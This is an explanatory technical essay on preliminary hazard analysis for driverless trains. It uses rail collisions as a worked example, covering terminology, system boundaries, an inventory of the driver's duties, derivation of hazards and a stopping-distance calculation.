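# Preliminary hazard analysis for automated systems that replace a human operator, with rail collisions as the worked example

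## What a preliminary hazard analysis is and when it is done

A preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) is a safety study that engineers do before designing a system in detail. It lists the accidents the system could be involved in, what could lead to each one, how severe it would be and what the design has to do about it.

Suppose one train runs into the back of another. Half a minute earlier, the second train was standing on the line and the first was heading for it. Before that, the automatic system driving the first train had applied power when it should have braked. This sequence traces the harm back to the behaviour of one piece of equipment, which is the part a designer can do something about while the equipment is still a set of drawings.

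### What goes in and what comes out

When a PHA begins, there is little to analyse. In *System Safety Analytical Technology Preliminary Hazard Analysis*, a method paper he wrote at Boeing, Ericson (1969) listed the material an analyst could count on having at that point, which was the customer's requirements, block diagrams, conceptual drawings and procedures, and studies comparing design options. The analyst divides the system into sections small enough to work on and looks in each for hazards to people, equipment or the mission. Ericson named four ways to find them: checklists, experience from related programmes, engineering judgement and intuition. He supplied four checklists, including one of energy sources such as fuels, storage batteries and falling objects, but warned that no single list is ever adequate.

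Rail practice draws on the same mixture. In *Safety of Railway Control Systems*, Guenab, Boulanger and Schön (2013) described specialists working from experience and judgement, along with guide lists that they update with operating experience. CLEARSY's *The Preliminary Hazard Analysis* (2020), a short guide from a rail safety firm, also starts from a set of known hazards. Such lists record what has already gone wrong. In *Expert System Based on Ontology and Interpretable Machine Learning*, Hadj-Mabrouk (2025) held that there is always a dangerous scenario nobody has thought of, and gave as examples a forgotten tool that connects two distant points and a rat that gnaws through insulation.

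According to Rausand (2005), a preliminary hazard analysis identifies the hazards and the events that may lead to an accident, ranks those events by severity, and determines the controls and follow-up actions they require. Ericson recorded all this in a table of eleven columns, and his example of a missile carrying explosives shows how quickly the analysis leads to requirements. The dangerous condition is explosives exposed to an environment that could ignite them. The accident is inadvertent ignition, which a premature signal, a shock or a wrongly connected cable could cause. The analyst cannot remove the explosives, so he or she writes requirements that make ignition less likely. For instance, no single failure may both arm and ignite the charge, and it must be impossible to join the connectors the wrong way.

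The analyst uses the last column of Ericson's table to note whether the design team has adopted each measure and whether it works. Rail engineers keep this information in a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, its causes and the status of its requirements.

A preliminary hazard analysis is called "preliminary" because it comes first, but Ericson admitted that the word is misleading. Teams keep updating the analysis as the design matures, and he wanted readers to take its contents as broad, not provisional.

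### Its place in the life cycle

Ericson wanted the PHA to start at the concept stage because late safety requirements can force costly redesign. Even if a project started its safety work late, he wanted the PHA done before every other analysis, so that planners could use its results to decide where the remaining effort should go.

European railways follow EN 50126, the standard for specifying and demonstrating a railway system's reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. Its life cycle starts with a concept and a definition of the system and its conditions of use, followed by risk analysis, system requirements, allocation of safety requirements to subsystems, design, manufacture, installation and validation. The PHA is part of the risk analysis and informs the requirements. Guenab and colleagues observed that owners and authorities are mostly responsible for the concept and the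 definition, and suppliers for everything from risk analysis to validation. A supplier may therefore start the PHA from someone else's definition, and any gap in that definition carries over into the hazard list. Later analyses are more detailed. In Hadj-Mabrouk's sequence, a functional safety analysis accompanies the design, and a study of how individual parts fail accompanies hardware production.

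In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, a study of automatic train operation (ATO) without a driver, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) treated the EU regulation on the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment (402/2013) as mandatory and used the standard EN 50126 to supplement it on limited points. They defined the system, identified the hazards, classified each by the severity of the accident it could cause, chose how to judge whether the risk was acceptable, and derived safety requirements. A preliminary hazard analysis covers the early steps of that sequence and a first version of the requirements.

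Engineers disagree about how early to do a preliminary hazard analysis (PHA). On a system safety mailing list, Mencke (2013), in *Preliminary Hazard Analysis*, reported several approaches in the rail sector. One started from a list of hazardous events, such as collision, and linked them to the system's functions. Boulanger (2013) replied that analysts do a PHA without knowing how the system breaks down into parts, by selecting the feared events relevant to the system. In the same thread, another contributor saw no point in much analysis before a design proposal exists, and compared the task to building a child's model railway, where one proposes a layout and then checks whether the pieces fit it.

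The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An analyst can list collisions, and the situations that lead to them, before there is any design. To say what the automatic system would have to do wrong to cause a collision, the analyst needs to know at least the system's purpose and boundaries, but not yet its internal design.

### From missiles to metros

According to Rausand and Haugen, in *History of Risk Assessment*, the PHA dates from 1966, when it was used to meet the US Department of Defense's demand for safety studies at every stage of a system's development. Ericson's paper gave a second name, gross hazard analysis, in 1969, the year the department issued its general safety standard, MIL-STD-882. The department's 1977 revision, *System Safety Program Requirements*, required a PHA for each alternative concept at the start of a programme and treated it as the framework for all later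 hazard analyses. The PHA is Task 202 in a later edition, MIL-STD-882E. *How to do Preliminary Hazard Analysis with Mil-Std-882E* (2025), whose author has worked in system safety since 1996, lists it as one of three tasks that every project needs.

Railways were using the method by the mid-1990s at the latest. Hadj-Mabrouk collected collision scenarios from PHAs and other safety files for French transport systems, including the automated metros VAL and MAGGALY and the TVM430 signalling of the northern high-speed line.

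Analysts have not used the vocabulary of PHA consistently. Chopard-Guillaumof, Hadj-Mabrouk and Ganascia (1996), in *Towards A Computer-aided Assessment Of Railway System Preliminary Hazard Analysis*, complained that PHAs lacked a sound definition of their terms, their method and even their layout. Guenab and colleagues (2009, republished 2013) compared railway PHAs from manufacturers and owners and found the same term used for different concepts. According to the abstract of *Preliminary Hazard Analysis (PHA)*, practitioners also carry out the method in very different ways, with some reasoning from causes to accidents and others from accidents to causes. Hadj-Mabrouk repeated the complaint about terms in 2025.

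This difference in usage can cause practical problems. If a supplier uses "hazard" for an unwanted burst of power and the railway uses it for a train in another train's path, their hazard lists can both be complete and still not match line by line. A target for how rarely "the hazard" may occur then applies to a different event for each of them.

### One chain, several sets of labels

The table matches terms from five sources to the parts of the collision chain. The matches are approximate because the sources do not all divide the chain at the same points.

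| Source | In or by the system | State that can lead to the accident | Harmful event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericson | hazardous element, plus a triggering event | hazardous condition | potential accident |
| Department of Defense | no separate term | hazard | mishap |
| Guenab and colleagues | dangerous entity, feared event | dangerous situation, danger | potential accident |
| Hadj-Mabrouk | dangerous element | hazard, danger | potential accident |
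| Foreste and colleagues | functional failure | hazard, dangerous situation | accident |
| **Terms used from here on** | **system hazard** | **dangerous situation** | **accident** |

Some of the differences are larger than they appear in the table. Ericson counted hydrazine, a toxic rocket fuel, as a hazardous element simply because it was aboard. The Department of Defense counted fuel in the wrong place as a hazard but stated that the fuel itself was not one. For Guenab and colleagues, a "potential accident" can end without damage, for example when a train passes a restrictive signal and hits nothing. Rausand's "accidental event" may lead to an accident, so it comes before the collision.

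From here on, an *accident*, or accidental event, is the harmful event itself, such as one train striking another. Rausand uses "accidental event" in a different sense. A *dangerous situation* is a state of the railway that can lead to an accident. A *system hazard* is a behaviour of the system under study, seen at its boundary, that creates a dangerous situation. A *barrier* is anything outside that system that can prevent a dangerous situation from becoming an accident or reduce the harm.

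One of Hadj-Mabrouk's scenarios illustrates these terms. An automated line has two autopilots at a terminus, one active and one in reserve. Train T1 has turned back and stands at the departure platform while train T2 arrives. The active autopilot has deleted an old route from its memory, but a failure has prevented the reserve from doing the same. The mismatch triggers an alarm, and the control centre switches to the reserve, which lets T2 reverse, and the two trains collide.

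The collision is the accident, and the dangerous situation is T2 moving into conflict with T1. If the system under study is the pair of autopilots, the system hazard is that the pair permits a movement along a route it should have deleted. The failure to delete the route is a cause of that hazard inside the system boundary, and later, more detailed analyses can trace it. The switch-over, which exists to keep the trains running, made a harmless discrepancy dangerous.

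### Trains without drivers

Railways classify automation by grades of automation (GoA), which divide tasks between staff and equipment. In GoA1, a driver drives the train by hand. In GoA2, the equipment drives and stops the train, but a driver stays in the cab to start it, check that the track ahead is clear and take over when something goes wrong. In GoA3, the only staff member aboard is an attendant, who may work the doors and can take control in an emergency. In GoA4, no staff are needed aboard to run the train. For collisions, the largest change is from GoA2 to GoA3, because there is no longer a driver watching the track.

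A *movement authority* is permission for a train to run up to a stated point on the line. *Automatic train protection* (ATP) is an independent system that brakes a train if it exceeds its permitted speed or its movement authority. The usual reference in Europe is the European Train Control System (ETCS). According to Foreste and colleagues, ETCS fully controls both dangers if the data entered into it are correct. However, a tree across the rails does not by itself change the permitted speed or the movement authority. A GoA2 train relies on its driver to deal with such obstacles, and a GoA3 or GoA4 train needs a substitute for the driver.

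That substitute is often a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. The typical example is a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images. Hadj-Mabrouk's own software, which helps safety experts look for missing hazards and does not drive trains, shows the same principle on a small scale. It searches a set of accident scenarios for regularities. If every scenario with a certain dangerous element and a certain hazard also has a certain accident, the program infers that the first two imply the third. In his illustration, the rule rests on three scenarios, and a fourth could contradict it. He noted that the quality of what such a program learns depends largely on whether the examples are correct, complete and numerous enough.

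### The Europe's Rail report

Much of the worked material for a driverless train comes from the study by Foreste and colleagues. It is deliverable D8.3 of R2DATO, a project on automated train operation funded by the Europe's Rail Joint Undertaking under the EU's research programme. The latest revision is dated 19 December 2025. Gabriele Foreste of Hitachi Rail led the task. Contributors and reviewers came from other manufacturers, including Siemens, Alstom and CAF, and from railways such as SBB, DB and SNCF.

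The team analysed three modules of a GoA3 and GoA4 train. The Automatic Driving Module controls traction and braking. The Automatic Processing Module responds to incidents in place of the driver and the attendant. The Repository fetches route and mission data from the trackside and reports incidents back. The team calls its work a safety analysis, not a PHA, but it serves the same purpose. They wrote it as an input to a design specification that they expected to change, and they delivered hazards, severities, barriers and first requirements, including a tolerable failure rate for each function.

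They also describe an early analysis that the designers only partly used. A predecessor project, X2Rail-4, identified hazards in version 0.3.0 of the specification and gave the designers the list, but had little further contact with them. By version 1.0.0 the designers had resolved only some of the points, and Foreste and colleagues found that safety gaps the earlier team had named were still open.

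The analysis was limited in two ways that matter for the collision example. The team worked bottom-up, from the failure of each function to its effects, and left the top-down analysis to a sister work package. They also excluded perception, the module that senses the train's surroundings, though they acknowledged that it is hard to separate from the module that reacts to its output in a safety analysis.

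## Defining the system and listing what the human operator did

An analyst studying how an automated train could cause a collision first has to define the system's boundary, list the train's operating modes and the people and equipment it exchanges information with, and record what the driver used to do. The driver's work is the hardest to list because much of it isn't in any specification.

### Two boundaries

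Suppose a driverless train stops because its sensors report an object on the line. An employee in the control centre decides it is a false alarm and lets the train continue, and the train hits a stationary wagon. If the analyst defines the system as the equipment that drives the train, the system worked correctly after stopping, because it moved only when it had permission. Defining the system as the whole railway includes the employee, so the analyst has to ask what happens when the employee is mistaken.

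European plans include restarts of this kind. Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023), from the same R2DATO project as the study by Foreste and colleagues, describes 21 situations that a driverless train should handle. After the train has stopped for an obstacle, either the onboard equipment lifts the stop once the obstacle has gone, or an incident manager in the control centre confirms that the train may continue.

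*Railway applications* (2011), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the hazard analysis behind IEC 62267, the safety standard for driverless metros. It covers the whole transport system and sorts hazards under six basic functions: ensuring the safe movement of trains, driving, supervising the guideway (the track and the space around it), supervising passengers as they board and alight, operating a train, and detecting and managing emergencies. For each hazard, the working group listed causes, triggers and safeguards that could make up for the missing driver. It left the choice of safeguards for each line to the transport authority and the safety regulator, because the risk they will tolerate depends on the local safety culture.

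Foreste and colleagues defined the system narrowly, as three on-board modules. The specification assigns these modules 45 functions: 14 to the Automatic Driving Module, 22 to the Automatic Processing Module and 9 to the Repository. Automatic train protection, the track and the staff are outside the system and enter the analysis only as sources of data or as barriers.

The narrow boundary makes the analysis precise. For example, one of the 45 functions is "regulate traction and braking effort". An analyst can ask what happens if its traction request is too high, and a supplier can act on the answer. If the function were simply "driving", it would be much harder to tell which equipment has to change.

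The wide boundary includes work that automation has moved elsewhere. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) includes a simulation in the Netherlands of trains running at GoA2, with a driver still in the cab. Traffic and network controllers had more work because the information from the automatic trains did not fit their traffic management system and procedures. An overloaded controller can contribute to a collision, but an analysis limited to on-board functions would miss this cause.

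It therefore makes sense to start with a wide system boundary and then narrow it. The analyst can first consider the whole railway to find every duty that somebody has to perform, then use the narrower boundary to identify which ones the new equipment takes over. The analyst should name an owner for each duty left outside that boundary.

### Operating modes and interfaces

The same duty can matter a great deal in one operating mode and very little in another. Foreste and colleagues assumed that a GoA3 or GoA4 train runs in only two ETCS modes, Full Supervision and On Sight. In Full Supervision, ETCS supervises both the train's speed and how far it may go. In On Sight, a train may enter a stretch of line that another train already occupies, and it must go slowly enough to stop before any obstacle. ETCS limits the speed, but the driver must see the other train, so removing the driver removes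 one of the main protections against a collision in this mode.

To couple two trains, one has to run up to the other and touch it, so a train is meant to be standing in another's path. Foreste and colleagues could not properly identify the hazards of coupling because their specification described what the modules exchange, not how staff and trains carry out the operation. They asked for operational use cases that would describe coupling from the railway's side, and they needed the same for evacuations and other emergencies.

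The use cases from Europe's Rail add three modes to the list: driving in a depot, driving with reduced visibility, and passing from a line with ETCS to one with trackside signals. The on-board computer announces that last change to the driver, who acknowledges it. Without a driver, something else has to receive the announcement and respond.

That acknowledgement is also an interface, a point where information or a command crosses the boundary. The on-board modules have interfaces with the brakes, the doors, the horn, train protection, the trackside databases and the control centre. At each one, the analyst should note what crosses, in which modes, and who makes sure it is correct.

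### Written duties and unwritten ones

Some of a driver's duties are easy to list because somebody has already set out when they apply. The driver obeys signals, keeps to the speed limit, brakes for an obstacle and sounds the horn. Europe's Rail lists when to sound the horn, including for livestock near the line, a person on a level crossing, and anyone on a platform less than 2.2 metres from the centre of the track. In France, the list also includes a train passing on another track. An engineer can turn entries like these into requirements.

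Researchers find other duties only by watching drivers or asking them about their work. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* used interviews and field observation and found that metro drivers do much more than accelerate, brake and open doors. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) warned that automating a metro without accounting for the drivers' critical roles can reduce service quality and cause safety problems.

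One such duty is noticing that something is wrong. *The use of human senses by train drivers to detect abnormalities* drew on train dispatchers' written descriptions of disruptions and found that drivers use sight, hearing, smell and bodily feeling. A camera replaces at most one of these senses. None of the 21 European use cases is devoted to an odd noise or smell, although one covers an unusual impact or movement.

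Drivers do many things without instructions. For example, a driver who feels a jolt guesses whether the train has hit a branch or a person and decides whether to stop. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) argues that a fully automated railway open to its surroundings needs a system to detect such events. Earlier systems put an acceleration sensor on the front of the train. This can detect a collision at the front, but the damage is difficult to estimate from so few sensors, and a person still has to step in after a detection.

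An analysis that starts from the specification misses duties that were never written down. Foreste and colleagues took each output of each function in the specification and asked what would happen if it were missing, wrong, early or late. If the specification has no function for noticing a strange noise, analysts using this method never ask what happens when nobody notices one. The finished table still looks complete because every listed function has a row. Analysts can assess the loss of an unwritten duty only after someone adds it to the list.

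This worked for the horn. A driver who presses the button hears whether the horn sounds, without needing a rule to listen for it. The Automatic Processing Module can send the command to a broken horn and continue without detecting the fault. Foreste and colleagues noticed this and listed several possible remedies, including a daily test, a status signal from the train's control system and a microphone.

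It is also probably wise to include people who still drive by hand among the drivers the analyst asks, because drivers on a line that has run at GoA2 for years may have stopped doing some of the things that belong in the inventory. According to a desk study of Swedish operations in the Europe's Rail human factors report, drivers who move from GoA1 to GoA2 become supervisors and are more exposed to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill.

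### How train drivers judge danger

One unwritten duty that bears directly on collisions is judging whether a person or thing near the track will be in the way. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, asked 33 train drivers how they do this. All the drivers were men, with 1 to 45 years in the job, and they drove regional, long-distance or freight trains. Each looked at 15 pictures taken from the train's point of view, of scenes such as a busy platform, a child beside the track, a track worker and a fallen tree. The drivers rated how dangerous each scene was, explained why, and described what would make it less or more dangerous.

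The pictures were deliberately stills, so that drivers had to say what was missing. In a video, they might have taken in the movement without noticing that they relied on it.

Müller and Schmidt sorted 11,741 statements by subject. About 40% concerned people and 18.5% objects or animals, and most of the rest concerned the surroundings and the running of the train, such as its speed or how far the driver could see. Drivers' statements about objects mostly concerned what the object was, but with people, drivers also considered what they might be thinking. Statements of this kind made up 7.1% of the total, compared with 9.6% about who or how many people there were and 6.9% about where they stood. Drivers wondered what track workers knew, whereas with members of the public they were more concerned with intentions and state of mind.

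A picture of a pram on the rails drew the most remarks about intentions, although it showed no people. Several drivers expected a distraught mother to run after the pram.

A driver has to judge how dangerous an object is as well as identify it. The platform picture contained more people than any other, yet the drivers gave it the lowest average rating, 1.9 out of 10. Software could label every person in it correctly without determining whether to brake. Several drivers worried about a car some metres from a level crossing and approaching it, but not about the car already on the crossing, which they expected to be gone before the train arrived. Another picture showed a small yellow object on the rail. Some drivers took it for a brake shoe, which can derail a train. One thought it was a detonator, a small explosive that staff place on the rail as a warning, and inferred that a defective train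 was standing further along the line.

Müller and Schmidt concluded that no fixed set of rules would cover all such cases. They cautioned that the shares depend on the pictures they chose, and that a driver may mention something often because it is easy to describe. The questions invited drivers to imagine changes to the scene, which may have prompted some of the reasoning. Above all, the study did not test whether drivers use these cues at speed or whether the cues prevent collisions.

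*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) cites an estimate that human drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 40%. The low figure is not surprising, because trains need long distances to stop. The duty still belongs in the inventory, so that designers do not remove the driver's judgement without noticing that it was there. But they do not have to build a machine that reproduces the driver's reasoning about prams. They could fence the line or slow the train down instead.

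### The modules that replace the driver

The European specification splits the driver's work among four on-board modules: the three that Foreste and colleagues analysed, and a perception module that, according to Europe's Rail, "replaces the train driver's vision". The specification describes the Automatic Processing Module as "emulating the driver".

If someone is standing on the line, the system responds roughly as follows. Perception detects an object and classifies it as an obstacle. The processing module determines whether the obstacle is alive and, if so, sounds the horn. If it is human, the module predicts where the train would hit it and sends train protection a stopping point short of that place. The module repeats the prediction until the train has stopped or passed the point. If the train hits the person, the module requests an emergency stop. The response to non-human obstacles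 is more complicated. The module estimates how serious a collision would be and, if the operator's rules allow it, may let the train hit a harmless object at less than 50 km/h.

Each step needs a definition that a driver never had to supply. The contributors noted that there is no agreed definition of an obstacle. Their working definition was an object on the train's own track with a face of about 50 by 50 centimetres, though they acknowledged that a much smaller piece of stone or metal could derail a train.

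The designers of these use cases aim for perception and action at least as good as a driver's. They have not yet achieved this for the duty that Müller and Schmidt studied. They left obstacle tracking that anticipates movement to further investigation, and suggested that analysing pedestrian behaviour might need a separate safety concept. In the use case for an injured person beside the track, they remarked that telling normal from abnormal behaviour "may not be feasible" for the current perception system. This is useful to a hazard analyst because it puts the duty in writing and shows that no module fully performs it.

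A function can also be named without being fully specified. One of the 22 functions of the processing module is "Emulate action from driver", but Foreste and colleagues still had to list the driving rules and the module's specific reactions to dangerous situations among the points that needed clarification. An analyst who assumed from the function's name that the driver's reactions were covered would have missed this gap.

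Some of the driver's work goes to people elsewhere. After an unusual impact, the train stops and a supervisor at the operating company watches video from before and after the impact. If the alarm was obviously false, the supervisor resets it. If there is doubt, an emergency manager travels to the site, which can take a while. A remote driver may take over when the automation cannot continue. Each of these people sees less than a driver in the cab would have, and the inventory should record what information each one receives.

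### Why existing rules and systems offer little help

Under the EU regulation on risk assessment, an analyst can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The first two methods save work because other people have already dealt with the hazard.

Foreste and colleagues found codes of practice for only a few hazards. The ETCS specifications cover overspeeding and running past the movement authority. Two other codes applied to sanding, which improves the wheels' grip, and to passenger doors. Beyond these, they found no code written for GoA3 or GoA4 trains in a complex railway environment, and the existing codes were written for trains with a driver. A code may rely on the driver to notice or acknowledge something without treating this as a safety measure, so following the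 code exactly no longer gives the same protection without a driver. Where they could not tell whether a code still controlled a hazard, they estimated the risk explicitly, and they ended up doing this for most of their hazards.

Comparable systems were no help either, and Foreste and colleagues identified no hazards from them. For their hazard log, a comparable system had to have the same function, interface and operational context. They considered driverless metros, which seem the obvious candidate, and drew ideas from their safety analyses, but judged that metros differ too much from a main-line railway in how they operate and in their surroundings.

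They did not spell out the differences, but the European use cases suggest several, such as unprotected level crossings, wandering livestock, fallen trees and lines with different signalling systems. The IEC working group drew on experience from North America, Europe and Asia, but warned against applying its generic analysis even to a particular metro line without considering local conditions.

The driver can instead serve as a standard of comparison. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* takes this approach and discusses measuring performance by the distance to an obstacle when the driver detects it, the time left before the train reaches it, or the driver's reaction time. Distance does not work for an obstacle that appears suddenly. The paper regards safety records as the most realistic source of values for these measures, but such records count the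 collisions that occurred and may not show one that a driver prevented by sounding the horn early.

### An inventory of driver functions

The same paper distinguishes a task, which has steps and a goal, from a function, which has inputs and outputs. This distinction helps in writing the inventory. For example, "keep a good lookout" is a task, but it can be written as a function whose input is a view of the line and whose output is a report of what is on it. An analyst can then ask what happens if that report is wrong.

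The table below lists eleven functions of a main-line driver that are relevant to collisions. The middle column shows how each function is handled on a GoA4 train, where Foreste and colleagues or the Europe's Rail use cases provide an answer. The last column gives a question the project team should settle before deriving hazards. A team working on another railway would keep the first column, add to it after talking to its own drivers, and fill in the other two again.

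| What the driver did | Who or what does this now? | What remains to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to the permitted speed and the movement authority | Driving module; train protection brakes if it fails | Who checks the data entered into train protection? |
| Read signals beside the track | Perception, with a converter that turns the signal into a movement authority | What stops the train if perception reads the wrong signal? |
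| Checked that the line ahead was clear | Perception | How small an object must it find, and at what distance? |
| Judged whether a person or vehicle would get in the way | Processing module, in part | Who anticipates what people will do? |
| Sounded the horn and heard it | Processing module | How does the module know that the horn worked? |
| Slowed down in fog or glare | On-board system, which measures how far it can still see | Who sets the speed for each distance? |
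| Braked for an obstacle and decided when to go on | Processing module and train protection; sometimes an incident manager | What does the incident manager see before agreeing? |
| Noticed a jolt, an odd noise or a smell | Sensors for impacts and unstable running; a supervisor with video | Who notices the noise or the smell? |
| Warned the control centre and other trains | Repository and trackside system | Is the warning to other trains optional, as in the livestock use case? |
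| Checked that the train was ready to leave | Driving and processing modules | Who looks again if the doors report a fault? |
| Improvised when no rule fitted | Remote driver, incident manager or emergency manager | How long does the train wait, and is it safe where it stands? |

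## Deriving system hazards from a collision

Once a team has fixed the system's boundary and listed what the driver did, it can start from the collision and work down to what the new equipment would have to do wrong to cause it. Here the system is the automated driver, which consists of all four on-board modules, including the perception module that Foreste and colleagues left out. Faults in the track, the brakes or the signalling can also cause collisions, but they are outside this boundary and belong in other analyses.

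### The procedure in steps

1. Name the accident and split it by what the train hits.
2. For each kind of collision, describe the states of the railway that can lead to it. These are the dangerous situations.
3. For each dangerous situation, ask what the automated driver could do, or fail to do, to bring it about. The answers are the system hazards.
4. Note the operating modes in which each hazard matters.
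5. Write down what else has to happen before the situation becomes a collision.
6. Give each hazard a limit, such as a distance or a time, so that someone reading the train's data recorder could tell whether the hazard occurred.
7. Stop when the next answer would describe the inside of the system, and leave the remaining causes to later analyses.
8. Enter the result in a worksheet, with first ideas for measures.

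Analysts have long disagreed about whether to work from causes to accidents or from accidents to causes. According to *Preliminary Hazard Analysis (PHA)*, the method is generally classed as inductive in theory, but in practice analysts mostly work deductively, as in a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and branches down to its causes. Guenab and colleagues considered it valid to work only from accidents to causes if the analyst has a complete list of accidents. A list of collisions can be nearly complete, because a train can hit only a few kinds of thing.

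Mencke was more doubtful. An analyst who starts from a list of hazardous events and picks the accidents the system is supposed to prevent may overlook those the system itself can cause. Working downwards also requires the analyst to know the effects of failures in advance, so Mencke preferred to start from the failures.

The objection applies to driverless trains. A team listing the accidents that obstacle detection prevents would not include "passenger hit after leaving a stopped train", yet an automatic stop in the wrong place could lead to it. Splitting collisions by what the train hits helps a little, because the categories do not depend on what the system is for. The team still has to check the finished list by starting from what the system does and working out which accidents could follow.

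### What the train can hit

How analysts classify collisions depends on what they want to know. The US rail safety regulator's *Collision Hazard Analysis Guide* for commuter and intercity railways (Federal Railroad Administration, 2007) separates collisions with other trains, road vehicles and fixed objects. It also distinguishes trains led by a locomotive from those led by a cab car (a passenger coach with driving controls), because the crash dynamics and results may be quite different.

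Caltrain (2009), a commuter railway in California, used ten collision scenarios in its own PHA. Six take place at level crossings and involve cars, trucks or a pedestrian. In the other four, the train hits fallen freight, a locomotive, a flat immovable object or a derailed train.

For an automated driver, it is more useful to ask how the equipment could know that something is there. The signalling system keeps track of other trains, and the route data can include the position of a buffer stop. A fallen tree or a person appears in neither, so a sensor has to find them. Whether a locomotive or a coach leads the train makes no difference at this stage, although it will matter when the team rates severity. This gives four kinds of collision:

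- with another train, from behind, head-on or from the side
- with a road vehicle or an object on the track
- with a person
- with a buffer stop

Some hazards are worth separating even when the damage may be the same. Caltrain separated a car that drives around a closed crossing gate from a car that is fouling the track, or in the way of trains. A stationary car could have been on the track for a minute before the train arrived, so an automated driver has a chance of avoiding it. A car that drives around the gate may appear only seconds before the crash, which may leave the automated driver no chance of avoiding it.

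The Federal Railroad Administration doubted that one analysis could serve every railway. It recommended touring the line, photographing places that could cause trouble, then discussing the photographs as a team. Its examples include a siding from which freight cars could roll onto the main line, a road bridge from which vehicles could fall, and an unprotected bridge support close to the track.

It also recommended that railways consider secondary collisions, which follow a derailment. In 1998 a wheel broke on a German high-speed train near Eschede. The train kept running for two miles and derailed fully only when it reached a turnout, where one track branches off another, close to the supports of a bridge. The accident killed 101 people. Derailment needs its own analysis, but this accident is also relevant to collisions, because stopping the train within those two miles might have prevented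 it from hitting the bridge. Noticing when something is wrong with the train is one of a driver's unwritten duties.

### From collisions to dangerous situations

Three dangerous situations cover most of these collisions.

*The train is beyond its movement authority.* It may run into the back of another train standing on the next stretch of line. On a single track, it may meet a train coming the other way. At a junction, it may stop with its front end across the path of a train on the converging track, which then hits it from the side. The signalling system sets movement authorities to keep trains apart, so this one situation can lead to a rear-end, head-on or side collision.

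*The train is unable to stop within the clear distance.* The clear distance is the length of track between the train and the first thing it could hit. This situation covers collisions with road vehicles, objects, people and buffer stops, and with other trains where the rules allow two trains on the same stretch.

The hazard should be written as the train getting too close to an obstacle at too high a speed, because the automated driver can influence that. "Tree on the line" does not work as a hazard, because the automated driver did not put the tree there, and a tree three kilometres ahead is not yet a danger to a train that can stop in one. The problem is clearer with people, because "person near the track" would describe almost every arrival at a station.

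*The train is moving the wrong way.* It may set off backwards, or roll back while starting uphill, and hit a train, a person crossing the line or a buffer stop behind it. Sensors facing the intended direction of travel would not detect any of these.

The operating mode changes which situations apply. In On Sight mode, a train can hit the one ahead without leaving its movement authority, so the analyst has to rely on the clear distance instead.

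During coupling, the trains are supposed to touch, so the dangerous situation is instead a train approaching faster than a safe coupling speed. Foreste and colleagues cited a requirement for driverless metros that this speed be set so that the jerk does not endanger passengers. They could not establish whether main-line trains have an equivalent restriction or which equipment would enforce it.

Some collisions do not lead to a system hazard. If another train runs into the back of a correctly stopped driverless train, or a truck falls from a bridge just in front of a moving one, the automated driver may have worked correctly. The analyst should keep these collisions in the analysis and name somebody outside the system boundary to deal with them. The Federal Railroad Administration acknowledged that road users, neighbours and contractors introduce many hazards that a railway cannot remove by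 itself, and advised railways to approach the organisations that can.

### From dangerous situations to system hazards

The analyst then identifies how the automated driver could put the train in each situation, for example by acting too late, too little, at the wrong time or not at all.

A train can pass the end of its movement authority if the automated driver does not act on a stop signal, or brakes too late or too gently. Train protection should then brake the train independently. If it does so before the train reaches the limit, it prevents the dangerous situation as well as the collision.

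One reason a train can become unable to stop within the clear distance is that the automated driver has set the permitted speed too high. Train protection also supervises speed, but it can't always catch this error. Under the specification that Foreste and colleagues analysed, the driving module calculates its maximum speed from limits that train protection sends it. If somebody has entered the wrong data into train protection, both will allow the same excessive speed.

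Even at the correct speed, the automated driver may fail to report an obstacle in time, or may report it and then fail to brake. These failures look the same from outside the train, because in both cases no braking request reaches the brakes. They still merit separate entries because the report passes between two modules that different suppliers may build, and the supplier of one cannot correct a failure in the other. The analyst should also keep the combined hazard, "no braking for an obstacle", above the two entries, so that readers can still see what the railway needs from the two modules together.

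A train that has stopped correctly can become dangerous again when it restarts. The automated driver may release the stop while the obstacle is still there, or act on a mistaken confirmation from the control centre. In both cases, the hazard analysis needs an entry for the automated driver's part in the restart.

A train moves the wrong way if the automated driver selects the wrong direction or applies too little power when starting uphill. The train protection system's roll-away protection counters this, but it brakes only after the train has moved a distance set by national rules. Whether that distance is harmless depends on what is behind the train.

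Another hazard is that the automated driver does not sound the horn to warn a person on the track, who may then not know that a train is coming. Foreste and colleagues noted that track workers have other protection, because staff are trained and railways block tracks while people work on them. They did not count fences, platform safety lines or crossing equipment, since they did not know the conditions on each line.

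### How late is too late?

"Obstacle not reported in time" is still too vague to test. To make it precise, the analyst has to calculate the train's stopping distance.

The figures below are illustrative. A real project would use its own train's braking performance, including on wet rails. In this example, a train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) reaches full braking 2 seconds after the obstacle report, then decelerates at 0.7 m/s².

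The stopping distance has two parts:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

During the delay, the train covers 44.4 × 2, or about 89 metres. Braking takes 44.4² ÷ 1.4, or about 1,411 metres. The train therefore needs about 1,500 metres to stop.

Suppose perception reports a fallen tree at 800 metres. The train travels 89 metres before it brakes, which leaves 711 metres. Its speed at the tree is the square root of 44.4² − 2 × 0.7 × 711, which is about 31.3 metres per second, or 113 km/h. The train hits the tree at more than two-thirds of its original speed, even though perception found the tree and the train braked as designed.

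| Distance to the obstacle when perception reports it | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1,500 m | Stops just short |
| 1,400 m | 43 km/h |
| 1,200 m | 74 km/h |
| 800 m | 113 km/h |
| 400 m | 141 km/h |

A report that comes only 100 metres late leads to a collision at 43 km/h, because a braking train loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance.

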